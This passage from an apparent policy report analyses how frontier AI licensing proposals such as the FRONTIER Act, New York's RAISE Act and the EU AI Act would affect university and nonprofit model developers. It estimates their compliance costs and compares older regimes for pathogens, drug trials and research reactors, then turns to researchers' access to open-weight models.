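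National supercomputers are much faster. Alps in Switzerland has a little over 10,000 chips of similar speed and could reach 10^26 FLOP in about nine months. JUPITER in Germany has about 24,000 and would need four months, or six for Consortium B's run of 1.5×10^26 FLOP. These times assume the machine does nothing else. A project like B is possible, but for half a year a government would have to turn away the climate scientists and physicists who normally use the machine.

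### What academic models have used

A common estimate of a language model's training compute is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct the weights.

The Swiss federal universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released Apertus in September 2025 after training it on the Alps supercomputer. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which implies about 6.3×10^24 FLOP of training compute. Two months later, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit lab in Seattle, released Olmo 3. Its 32-billion-parameter version was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, or roughly 1.2×10^24 FLOP.

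| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^26 | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | 1.2×10^24 | 1.2% | 1 month |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 5.8×10^24 | 5.8% | 5.5 months |
| Apertus (ETH Zurich and EPFL) | 6.3×10^24 | 6.3% | 6 months |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1×10^25 | 21% | 20 months |
| Consortium B's model | 1.5×10^26 | 150% | 12 years |

A successor to Apertus could use ten times as much compute and still stay below 10^26 FLOP. An academic exemption from a law with that threshold would therefore make no difference to Apertus or Olmo 3.

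However, Apertus used slightly more compute than Kimi K2.5, a far more capable Chinese model, so a threshold low enough to cover efficient models like Kimi K2.5 would cover Apertus too. The threshold in the earlier example, which starts at 10^26 and falls by a factor of three each year, would reach Apertus after about two and a half years and Olmo 3 after about four.

### Sparing researchers with a threshold

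A threshold can exempt researchers without lawmakers having to define research. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested after he vetoed SB 1047, describes thresholds as imperfect but often necessary. It recommends that lawmakers first decide what a policy should achieve and then choose a measure that fits. It also recommends letting them replace the measure as well as update the threshold's value.

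A licensing requirement could depend on how many people use a model. This would spare most academic projects, but it suits open weights poorly because a developer cannot count the people running downloaded copies. It would also apply only after release, when a licence could no longer prevent publication.

The FRONTIER Act gives officials less flexibility than Bommasani and colleagues recommend. Under the U.S. House text, the Under Secretary of Commerce must review the thresholds at least every two years but may only raise them. A change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. Raising the compute threshold to 2×10^26 FLOP would exempt B and still cover Company A, but it would also exempt any company that had used the same amount of compute as B. The bill does not let the Under Secretary exempt universities as a group or add a revenue test to the lowest tier.

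The earlier June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), did have such a test. A company counted as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million in the previous calendar year. A developer with more than $500 million was "large", regardless of its AI spending. In July the sponsors removed the revenue floor from the lowest tier and added the spending test to the large tier.

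The table shows how both versions apply to developers that have each trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. The university spends $150 million on its model, and the nonprofit receives $400 million a year in gifts and spends all of it on AI.

| Developer | June draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium B, with no revenue | Not covered | Lowest tier |
| Single university with $3 billion in yearly revenue | Large | Lowest tier |
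| Company D, which earned $30 million in three years | Not covered | Lowest tier |
| Nonprofit funded by gifts | Lowest tier, if gifts are revenue | Large, if gifts are revenue |

The July text is more sensible for the single university but less generous to B. Restoring the revenue floor would exempt B, but also D, which has already published frontier weights.

American accounting rules generally count gifts to a nonprofit as revenue, but not the money that investors put into a company. Neither version defines "gross revenue", so a regulator might well follow those rules. The nonprofit would then be large under the July text after spending $1.2 billion over three years, while D would stay in the lowest tier after spending $3.6 billion. Congress could avoid this disparity by basing the tiers on spending alone.

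### The FRONTIER Act and Consortium B

The July text has no exemption for universities, nonprofits or scientific research. The lowest tier therefore includes B if B is an "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce".

B could argue that university research is not commerce. That would probably fail, because the Supreme Court held in 1997, in a case about a nonprofit summer camp, that nonprofit status does not exempt an organisation from the Constitution's commerce clause. B would have a better argument if it studied the model only on its own machine. The July text added a condition that a foundation model must be "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", which such a model might not meet, but B would lose this argument if it published the weights.

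The word "entity" causes a more practical problem, because a research consortium is often not a legal entity. Every university that helped train the model might then count as a frontier developer. The members could agree that one of them will publish the transparency report and handle incidents, but a regulator would not necessarily accept that the others had no duties.

Coverage also has no end date, because an entity that "has trained" a frontier model remains a frontier developer. B's members could still have to report serious incidents years after the grant ended. If the consortium had been a separate legal body and had since dissolved, there might be nobody left to report them.

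The closest thing to a research exemption is the rule that sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deploying it. The rule would not cover sharing B's weights with a partner hospital that wanted to summarise patient records. Scientists also often use language models as tools without studying the models, and the rule would not help them.

Representative Trahan's revision could still add an exemption, but neither Lau and colleagues nor Broadband Breakfast mentions one among the changes she has announced. Her plan to preserve stricter state laws would not help B, which would still have to comply with the federal law even if every state exempted universities.

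### Exempting the institution

New York's RAISE Act is the clearest example of an exemption based on the type of institution. As the legislature passed it in June 2025, the act covered "large developers", defined as those that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for such models. Accredited colleges and universities did not count as large developers "to the extent" that they were doing academic research.

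At 40% efficiency, B's run would take about 104 million H100-hours, worth $208 million at $2 an hour. If New York valued public supercomputer time at market prices, only this clause would have kept B's universities out of the act.

The legislature rewrote much of the act in 2026, replacing the spending test with a revenue test like California's. A university relying on the clause would need to check that it is still in the act. The university would need the clause more than before, because tuition and hospital income could put its revenue over the new threshold.

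The clause is easy to apply to an ordinary university project, but it excludes comparable research organisations. Ai2 publishes its models, data and code much as an academic group would, but it would not qualify because it is not a university. Independent medical research institutes and public supercomputing centres would not qualify either. Legislators could add nonprofit research bodies to the list, but the wider exemption would be easier to abuse because founding a nonprofit is much easier than founding an accredited university.

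The words "to the extent" limit abuse by universities. If a university trained a model for research and then sold access, the exemption would cover the research but presumably not the sales. Publishing weights is harder to classify. Academics normally publish their results so others can check them, and a model's weights are arguably part of the result. On that reading, the exemption would cover releasing the weights, which a licence on open weights is meant to control.

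### Exempting the activity

The EU's AI Act excludes certain activities, whether a university or a company carries them out. It does not apply to a model developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. A university can lose these exclusions if its work goes beyond those limits.

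Apertus shows how hard it would be to meet the "sole purpose" condition after publication. Its developers allowed commercial use, and Swisscom, a Swiss telecommunications company, offered the model to business customers. The developers also designed Apertus with the AI Act's transparency duties in mind, which suggests that they did not expect the research exclusion to exempt the model.

A university has two other arguments. Under EU law, placing a product on the market means supplying it as part of a commercial activity, even for free, and the Commission's general guide to product rules suggests that occasional supplies by charities usually fall outside this. A recital to the AI Act, part of its explanatory introduction, also indicates that people who develop models for scientific research should not have the duties of model providers. But recitals do not create exemptions by themselves,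 and the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models treat uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market. B would be unwise to rely on either argument if it published its weights in Europe.

China's 2023 generative AI measures make a similar distinction. They do not apply to universities, research institutes, companies or other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering services to the public in mainland China. A university could train a model of any size for its own researchers, but the rules would apply if it opened a public chatbot.

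It is less clear whether the measures cover a Chinese university that only published weights. They define a provider as someone who uses the technology to offer a service, including through an API, and a download page may not count as one. If a company built a public chatbot from the weights, the company would be the provider. This sensibly regulates the party that deals with users, but does little about someone who downloads the weights and runs them privately.

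Exempting an activity fits a release licence better than exempting an institution. Officials can leave researchers alone while they train and study a model, and review it only when the researchers want to publish it. The main weakness, as with any release licence, is that nothing would require B to protect a dangerous model from theft before publication. Under the FRONTIER Act, B would at least have to report a theft if the unreleased model counted as a frontier model.

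### Hard cases

The table shows how the rules would treat four harder cases, assuming the models are trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The New York column uses the June 2025 text.

| Case | New York | EU | China | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University publishes weights | Exempt if publication counts as research | Probably covered | Unclear | Covered |
| University and company run a joint lab | Only the university's research is exempt | Exempt while research is the sole purpose | Exempt until it serves the public | Covered |
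| Startup takes over a university's model | Covered if it gets all the rights | Probably covered once it markets the model | Covered if it serves the public | Unclear |
| Nonprofit becomes a frontier developer | Not exempt | Covered once it markets a model | Covered once it serves the public | Covered from its first frontier model |

A university's published weights are as useful to an attacker as a company's. Regulators would lose some information if a university were exempt from a reporting duty, but exempting it from a licence would let it release weights without review, and that release couldn't be undone.

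A company could use a joint laboratory to exploit an exemption for institutions. Suppose it pays a university $200 million to train a model, provides most of the engineers, and gets the right to use the result in its products. If the university is legally the developer, the company might claim the project is academic research. The FRONTIER Act makes this harder because it also covers an entity that "initiated" the training, which could describe the company. If the laboratory is a separate body, its tier would depend on whether the company controls it, and the bill does not define control. Two partners with equal shares could each argue that neither controls it.

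Under New York's June 2025 text, if a developer transferred all of its intellectual property rights in a model, the new owner became the large developer. But universities usually license their inventions to startups instead of selling them, and often keep the right to use them in teaching and research. A startup with such a license would not have become the large developer, and the university might still have been exempt for its academic work, which could have left nobody responsible for a commercial frontier model.

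Under the FRONTIER Act, the university that trained the model would remain its developer. The startup did not train it, so it might have no duty to publish a report unless it fine-tuned the model and regulators added the original compute to its own. The same unclear wording affects Nonprofit C. Emergency orders would reach further, binding the university's "successors and assigns", which could include the startup. By default, they would apply to fine-tuned or merged versions of the model, and they would also apply to any later model that learned in substantial part from its outputs. A law could close the reporting gap by giving the duties to anyone who acquires commercial control of a frontier model through a sale or an exclusive licence.

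OpenAI's history shows the risk of exempting nonprofits permanently. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and in 2019 created a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. Training GPT-3, its leading model of 2020, took about 3×10^23 FLOP. Less than three years later, GPT-4 took about 70 times as much. An exemption for nonprofits and the companies they control would therefore have covered GPT-4, a commercial product with millions of users. A nonprofit that started at the scale of Apertus and grew at the same pace would be training models with more than 4×10^26 FLOP within three years.

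The FRONTIER Act's size tests handle growth better because the bill reapplies them on the first day of each month. A nonprofit would move up a tier once its revenue and spending were high enough, whatever its tax status. Legislators who still wanted to exempt small nonprofits could use the same method and end the exemption when an organisation's spending or compute passed a fixed level. They would also need to count spending by any company the nonprofit controlled, since OpenAI did its most expensive work through a subsidiary.

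## What would compliance cost a university or nonprofit lab?

A university without an exemption needs money for compliance, and usually staff, but how much depends on the law. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, Consortium B would only have to publish a transparency report and report serious incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, it would also have to evaluate its model, reduce the risks and protect the weights, because it trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A full licence could add a written risk framework and an independent audit.

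### The duties one by one

A risk framework sets out which capabilities a developer considers too dangerous, how it tests for them and who decides what to do about them. B could borrow much of the text from the frameworks that large companies publish. But a research director at one member university has no authority over professors at another, and so lacks a company chief executive's power to hold back a release.

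Dangerous-capability tests would probably cost the most. Large AI companies employ specialists in drawing out a model's most harmful behaviour. Universities also have biologists and security researchers, sometimes better ones, but they are busy with their own grants and students, and few have fine-tuned a large model to be harmful. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it assumed an attacker with at least $1 million of computing. Ruling out harm from such an attacker would take a similar budget, and B might need that budget twice, once for biology and once for hacking.

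A company that sells access to its model already guards the weights because they are its main asset. Universities run fairly open networks, and public supercomputers give accounts to many outside researchers. An open-weight project pays to secure its weights only until release, so a 90-day review would also add 90 days of security costs.

American universities that spend a lot of federal money already hire auditors every year to check their grants. Those auditors know little about AI safety, and firms that do may be scarce. Amuse on X, a conservative opinion newsletter, argues that compliance departments are a fixed cost and that a shortage of qualified assessors would hurt a lab of 12 engineers far more than a company with $5 billion in revenue. It gives no cost data, but the argument would apply to any licence that made a university or nonprofit lab compete with OpenAI for the same auditors.

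Incident reporting takes little work until an incident happens. The EU's code of practice then gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A large company has staff on call at weekends, but B could miss these deadlines because its contact person might be a doctoral student who graduated last year.

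Turnover also makes record keeping harder. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, describes the problem at university reactors in its *Regulatory Analysis for Non-Power Production or Utilization Facility License Renewal Final Rule*. Staff had left, few people remembered how the safety reports had changed, and some universities submitted reports that did not match the terms on which they were operating.

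Legal exposure is the hardest cost to estimate. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general who opt in seek fines of up to $1 million a day alongside the US Attorney General. A company can put a risky project in a subsidiary to limit its liability. But if a consortium is only an agreement between universities, each member might have to pay from its own funds, and its lawyers might turn down the project to avoid a small chance of a very large fine.

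### Published estimates

Most official estimates cover duties other than frontier licensing. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act put compliance at about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. High-risk uses include screening job applicants. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that in 2024 Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated compliance at about $600,000 to get started and $100,000 a year for each high-risk system. The German figure is dozens of times higher, so the two estimates almost certainly cover different work.

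Neither estimate covers a general-purpose model like B's, because EU legislators added the rules for such models later. The code of practice gives no figure either, and says only that assessing and mitigating systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources". *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The chapter would apply to B's model, but not to Apertus unless the Commission designated it as a model with systemic risk.

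State legislatures' fiscal analyses are little help because they normally estimate what a bill will cost the state's own agencies. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act lists the duties and penalties but does not estimate their cost.

### A budget for Consortium B

Apart from the $1 million of computing for each kind of test, the figures below are guesses. They assume that each person costs $200,000 a year including overheads, and that B prepares for two years and remains responsible for the model for three years after release.

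| Duty | Work assumed | Full licence | FRONTIER Act, lowest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk framework | One person for a year | $0.2 million | Not required |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Four people for a year, plus $2 million of computing | $2.8 million | Not required |
| Weight security | One person for two years, plus $0.6 million of equipment and outside checks | $1.0 million | Not required |
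| Independent audit | An outside firm at $0.3 million, plus one person for six months | $0.4 million | Not required |
| Incident reporting | A quarter of one person's time for three years | $0.15 million | $0.15 million |
| Records and transparency report | One person for a year, or three months for the report alone | $0.2 million | $0.05 million |
| Legal advice and insurance | Outside firms | $0.3 million | $0.1 million |
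| Total | | $5.05 million | $0.3 million |

The full licence would cost B $5 million. B's training run would cost about $208 million at market prices, but B gets its computing free and spends its cash mostly on people. If it employs 25 researchers for two years, its cash budget is $10 million, and the licence would take half of it. The same bill would be about 0.25% of the $2 billion that Company A spent on AI in three years. The FRONTIER Act's lowest tier would take 3% of B's cash, which B could probably afford.

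The total cost depends mainly on the tests. If they cost twice as much, the total would rise to $7.85 million. S.5616 would have treated Nonprofit C as a developer, and a full set of tests for a single release would cost more than half of its $5 million budget.

### What academics feared from SB 1047

Academics argued publicly about these costs in 2024, while California's legislature was debating SB 1047. In an August essay for Fortune, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford wrote that the bill would harm academic research and smaller companies, which were already disadvantaged compared with the technology giants. She thought its shutdown requirement would make developers reluctant to share their work, leaving universities with fewer open models to study. Li had also co-founded World Labs, an AI start-up funded by Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against the bill. Other prominent academics,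 including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, supported it.

The final text justified only some of the fears. The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, so nobody would have needed the ability to switch off a downloaded model. Late amendments replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe with a more familiar duty of reasonable care, and removed criminal penalties for false statements. The bill would also have started planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that researchers could use.

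Apart from B, no academic model of the time reached the bill's thresholds, so universities would have faced no direct cost for them. The bill valued computing at market prices, so free time on a supercomputer would not have kept B below the $100 million limit. B would probably have needed a written safety protocol, annual audits and a yearly statement of compliance, much like the full licence in the budget. Li's worry about losing open models had a firmer basis, since the original developer would have remained responsible for cheap modifications, but because the governor vetoed the bill, nobody can check what companies would have done.

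Li then co-led the California Report on Frontier AI Policy with Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. In it, Bommasani and colleagues favour public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, without endorsing any bill. They also urge states to align their rules, which they consider critical to reducing the burden on developers. Aligned rules would matter to a consortium with members in several states.

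### Pathogen research after 2001

Older licensing regimes provide measurements of compliance costs. After the 2001 anthrax letters killed five people, Congress tightened the rules of the Select Agent Program, the registration scheme for dangerous pathogens.

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the change. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside the rules. They measured cost by the number of papers published per million dollars of US funding. The table uses their averages as given by Morse (2015) in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, and the last column follows from those averages.

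| Organism | Papers per $1 million, before 2002 | After 2002 | Cost of a paper, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The cost per paper rose even for the control, where no new rules applied. Dividing by that increase gives a rise of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

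The rules probably did not cause all of that. Morse points out that the comparison does not account for the kind of research, the price of laboratory animals or the cost of high-containment experiments. Universities had also begun to make scientists charge more of their salaries to grants. Funding for the field rose sharply after 2001, and the extra money may have bought fewer papers per dollar. Morse's objections are sound, although he has an interest in the matter. He works at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps run the programme, and he co-chaired the committee that designed the first version of the rules.

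Contrary to some fears, Dias and colleagues found that the number of papers and authors grew after 2002 and that research did not concentrate in a few gatekeeper institutions. But authors left the field faster than in the control group. In surveys that Morse cites, about 40% of researchers said in 2004 and 2005 that they had used research money for security upgrades, and over 20% said the rules affected their collaborations. Yet 93.4% of the investigators in a later survey agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

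If B's costs rose by the same proportion as the cost of Ebola research did after adjustment, its $10 million project would cost about $15 million, which happens to match the budget above. The comparison is loose. A pathogen laboratory must guard its samples for as long as it keeps them, whereas B can stop guarding its weights once it publishes them. On the other hand, pathogen researchers received a great deal of new federal money, which B might not.

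The programme at first applied the same controls to every listed agent, which made work on the less dangerous ones needlessly hard. A 2010 executive order required officials to identify the agents with the greatest potential for mass casualties or economic damage, and a federal panel chose 13 for extra security. An AI regulator could likewise reserve the expensive tests for university models that a short screening had flagged.

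### Drug trials under the Clinical Trials Directive

The EU's Clinical Trials Directive of 2001 is closer to a licence for each model, because researchers needed official authorisation for every drug trial before enrolling patients. Member states implemented it between 2004 and 2006. Hartmann (2012), in *Impact assessment of the European Clinical Trials Directive*, counted trial applications in six countries and compared the yearly averages for the three years before the change and the three years after. The table leaves out Germany because many small academic trials there did not have to notify the authorities before the change, so its earlier count is too low.

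| Country | Academic trials per year | Change | Commercial trials per year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 592 to 256 | −57% | 656 to 576 | −12% |
| France | 310 to 247 | −20% | 885 to 727 | −18% |
| Netherlands | 292 to 246 | −16% | 405 to 351 | −13% |
| Spain | 130 to 104 | −20% | 446 to 556 | +25% |
| Italy | 153 to 260 | +70% | 433 to 479 | +11% |

The British figures are the most striking because academic trials fell nearly five times as far as company trials under the same Directive. Hartmann, an independent consultant who had no outside funding for the study, warns that there may be other causes. Britain's health service had added its own layers of research approval at about the same time. Each average also covers only three years, and the changes in Spain and the Netherlands were not statistically significant.

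*The Clinical Trials Directive* (Hartmann and Hartmann-Vareilles, 2006) lists the duties that academics found hardest. One institution had to act as legal sponsor for a trial that might run in dozens of hospitals. Insurance, quality checks and submissions to ethics committees cost more. The Directive relaxed its rules for noncommercial trials in only two ways, both limited to drugs already on the market and used as approved.

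Italy did the most to help academic trials. It waived their fees, arranged public payment for the drugs, and taxed pharmaceutical companies' promotional budgets at 5% to fund independent research. The number of academic trials rose by 70%. Then a 2009 decree set minimum insurance for trial participants. Many institutions responded by limiting the trials their staff could start, and the number of academic trials fell for the first time in eight years.

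Other figures come from people with a stake in the matter. Europe's largest independent cancer research network said that its trial costs rose by 85% and its new trials fell by 63%, according to *Low-risk trials for children and pregnant women threatened by unnecessary strict regulations*. *Activation of Investigator-Initiated Clinical Trials with a Pharmaceutical for Cancer Patients* finds that German regulators' statistics do not really support the claim of a 25% fall in trials overall, and that the clearer change was a shift from academic to commercial trials. As an example of how academics adapted, it reports that a society of children's cancer specialists in Germany, Austria and Switzerland ran 33 treatment trials in 2002 and 2 in 2017. Over the same period, the number of its clinical registries, which mostly record how patients fare under treatment, grew from 1 to 28.

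AI researchers might adapt similarly by training models just below the threshold, or by publishing a paper without the weights. But the Directive affected hundreds of small academic trials a year, whereas a licence requirement starting at 10^26 FLOP would affect hardly any academic models. The comparison would fit better if the threshold fell or the law covered everyone who fine-tunes a frontier model. University groups would then need separate approval for each of many small projects, as academic doctors did.

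### Research reactors

Many academics would want an AI law like the one that governs university reactors. The Atomic Energy Act directs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to regulate research reactors only as much as safety and security require, and to permit widespread and diverse research.

Even minimum regulation can be slow. The NRC licenses 31 operating research and test reactors, whose staff range from a single part-time employee to four or five full-time ones. They usually handle the licence on top of their normal jobs, so they can take a long time to answer the agency's questions. The agency also put off licence renewals after September 2001 to work on security and on converting reactors to less dangerous fuel, which created a backlog that lasted for years. The backlog did little harm to the universities because the law let a reactor keep running under its old licence while it waited,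 but B would have no old licence to rely on before its first release.

The NRC later dropped expiry dates for most research-reactor licences and instead required an updated safety report at least every five years. It expected the change to save licensees $5.5 million over 20 years, or about $9,000 a year per operating reactor, and to save the NRC itself $12 million. Most of the cost it expected to remove had therefore fallen on the regulator.

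Fees caused a sharper dispute. In July 1993, after a court questioned the exemption for universities, the NRC charged them annual fees for the first time, at about $62,000 for each research reactor. The agency's *Documents Comprising Regulatory History for Final Rule* (1994) records that many universities said the fee would use up a reactor's whole operating budget. The NRC received more than 200 comments, most of them in favour of restoring the exemption, and restored it in March 1994. It reasoned that society has to subsidise basic research because the knowledge it produces is useful to everyone and hard to charge for. Published weights fit that description almost exactly, including those that Company A gives away, but the NRC exempted only educational institutions. Other nonprofit research institutes could apply for an exemption individually, as a lab like Ai2 would have had to do.

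A university loses the exemption for a licence to hold nuclear material if the licence allows paid services, work under a government contract or distribution of the material, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. If an AI law copied that wording, publishing weights could count as distribution and end the exemption.

The case for minimum regulation of research reactors is partly that they are far smaller than power stations and therefore less dangerous. B's model used half as much training compute as A's but might be just as dangerous. The reactor example therefore supports giving B less paperwork and more time, but not weaker tests.

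### Ways to lighten the load

Fee waivers, though the obvious measure, are probably the least useful one for B. Even if a licence cost twice what the NRC charged in 1993, to allow for inflation, it would add only about $124,000 to a $5 million bill. The waiver mattered to reactor operators because their budgets were tiny, and it could matter to C for the same reason.

Government-run testing would reduce B's costs most. If officials tested B's model and B supplied one person for a year to support them, B's testing costs would fall from $2.8 million to $0.2 million, and its total costs to $2.45 million. But B might have to wait in a queue like the one at the NRC. A law could set a deadline and let B hire outside testers at public expense if the government missed it.

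The public computing centre could take over weight security, since it already controls the building, the user accounts and the logs. That would cut B's bill by another $1 million, to $1.45 million. The centre should not be held responsible for the model's behaviour, though, because it has no say over what B trains or publishes. A centre that could be fined for its users' models might do what the Italian hospitals did and stop accepting them.

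Universities could also share a compliance office. *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs* describes a consortium of American biocontainment laboratories that pool their experience of meeting the select-agent rules. A similar office for AI could write frameworks, keep records and receive incident reports. If five projects split the cost of these three tasks, B's share would drop from $0.55 million to $0.11 million and its total bill to about $1 million, a tenth of its cash. Taxpayers and other universities would pay most of the rest. The office would also remain after a project's grant ran out, which may matter more than the savings.

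With one licence for the whole consortium, the universities would not each have to file the same documents. But the university named on the licence would carry the liability for all the others, as sponsors do in European clinical trials. There, hospitals, their owners and state authorities had to sign layers of agreements to share the liability. The member universities should settle who pays for what before they apply, and the regulator could publish a standard contract, as Britain's health department did for clinical trials in 2006.

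The licence could also cover later versions of the same model. American drug researchers file one dossier before the first human test of a new drug and submit later trials as amendments. Under the Directive, European researchers needed a separate dossier for each trial in each country. If B's second model were a modest update of its first, an amendment would let officials check only what had changed.

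None of these measures deals with the fines. Italy had covered fees, drugs and funding, but academic trials still declined because of a single insurance rule. A legislature that wanted universities to apply for licences could cap penalties for noncommercial developers at a share of the project's budget, except where they knowingly broke the rules. With a 10% cap, B would risk $1 million in total, the amount the FRONTIER Act allows for a single day.

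## Would researchers lose or gain access to models?

Most academics who work on AI study models that someone else built. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that only 13.3% of papers in the field focused on pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Most of the others examined how finished models run or how to adapt them. These researchers would not normally need to apply for a release licence, but licensing would determine which models Company A and other developers could let them download.

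### What downloadable weights allow

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internals. With the weights, they can record the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) and change some of them to see how the answer changes. They can also retrain the model on different data and compare the two versions. A hosted service usually returns only text, although some companies sell limited fine-tuning.

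A researcher who has a model's weights can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model, whereas a company can change a hosted model without telling anyone. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of whether models could recognise prime numbers, in which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between March and June 2023. Neither version of GPT-3.5 is still available, so nobody can repeat the test on them.

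A chatbot also adds hidden instructions, filters and sometimes web search to the model, and an outsider cannot tell which part produced an answer. Researchers who have the weights can test the model without these additions. The Manhattan Institute describes tests in which CAISI, the US government's testing body, found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. This also happened with downloaded weights, so a filter on DeepSeek's website could not have been the only cause.

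Michaelov and colleagues sort research by what the researcher wants to learn:

| Research goal | Hosted service that returns only text | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some model can do a task | Enough | Enough |
| Measure how well a model performs | Enough only if the version stays fixed | Enough |
| Compare models | Also requires separating the model from the software around it | Enough |
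| Explain behaviour from outputs | Also requires information that companies withhold | Enough |
| Explain behaviour from internal workings | Not enough | Sometimes enough |

The last entry is "sometimes" because a researcher may also need the training data or code, for example to find out where a model learned a bias. Ai2 publishes these with its Olmo models, but most companies that release weights do not.

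### How much research uses open models

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) identified 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used language models as research tools or subjects. In 2026, 44.0% of the papers that used a single model family used an open-weight one, and 87.2% of those that used several included at least one open-weight family. These figures somewhat overstate how much research needs the weights themselves, because they would include papers that used an open model through a hosting company without downloading it.

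Research on models' internal workings depends far more heavily on access to weights. *Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues 1,026 findings from papers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Most of the findings that came from deliberately changing something inside a model involved open models. The counts are rough because a language model extracted the findings, but the result is unsurprising, since outsiders can seldom alter a closed model's internals.

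Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, found that 78% of the models adopted across science as a whole since 2019 were open. Scientists customised open models in 40% of cases and closed models in 18%. However, use of closed models grew by 423% a year between 2020 and 2023, mostly because of very large language models, while use of open models grew by 24% a year.

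### What a review would change

A frontier licence would not affect most scientific use of AI models. Nearly three-quarters of the models that scientists adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters, and many analysed images rather than text. Researchers also tend to use models that are at least three years old, so a 90-day review would make little difference to a biologist who classifies cells with an established model.

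Licensing would matter more to researchers who study the newest models. A 90-day wait would take up a quarter of a one-year fellowship, and a refusal could end the project. If a regulator let a company sell access to a model but refused to license the weights because the model was too good at hacking, outside researchers could not examine the weights to learn how it had acquired that skill or whether the skill could be removed. If the regulator refused every open model above a fixed capability level, these researchers could examine only models below that level while companies deployed better ones. Their findings would then be a less reliable guide to the models people used.

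If the United States refused to license an open-weight release, researchers could turn to foreign weights. Chinese model families accounted for 60.5% of open-weight use in the 2026 papers that Dunivin identified as using a single family, but much of that use was by researchers in China. Among papers with no visible Chinese connection, Dunivin estimates that 18.5% used a non-Chinese open model and 9.2% a Chinese one. American licensing decisions would therefore matter more to researchers outside China than one would expect from the overall share.

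### Who got into the 2026 previews

Closed models can also reach researchers late. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview in June, around 20 government-approved companies had access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Telegraph India's *Sol searching* reported that OpenAI did not name them. There is no public evidence that a university took part, and Axios described the participants as companies, which suggests that none did. OpenAI published results on a hacking benchmark that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had helped develop, but this doesn't show that they could use the model.

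OpenAI objected to making such previews the norm, saying they kept the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US*. The wider release followed within two weeks, so academics lost little time in this case.

The export controls on Anthropic's models, two weeks before the GPT-5.6 launch, were more disruptive. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, and researchers were among the customers who lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order*. Anyone halfway through an experiment on Fable 5 had to stop, which would not have happened with a downloaded model.

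Some members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for about 200 vetted organisations, kept access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview. Outlook Business and Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* name members such as Cisco and JPMorgan Chase but no universities, and according to Techzine the criteria for access are unknown. Anthropic had invited ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but withdrew the invitation after the order. In September Anthropic reportedly did not give the UK's AI Security Institute early access to Mythos 5.1, though similar American organisations had it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. University groups have little reason to count on an invitation when a government institute with specialist staff can be left out.

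### Structured access and its limits

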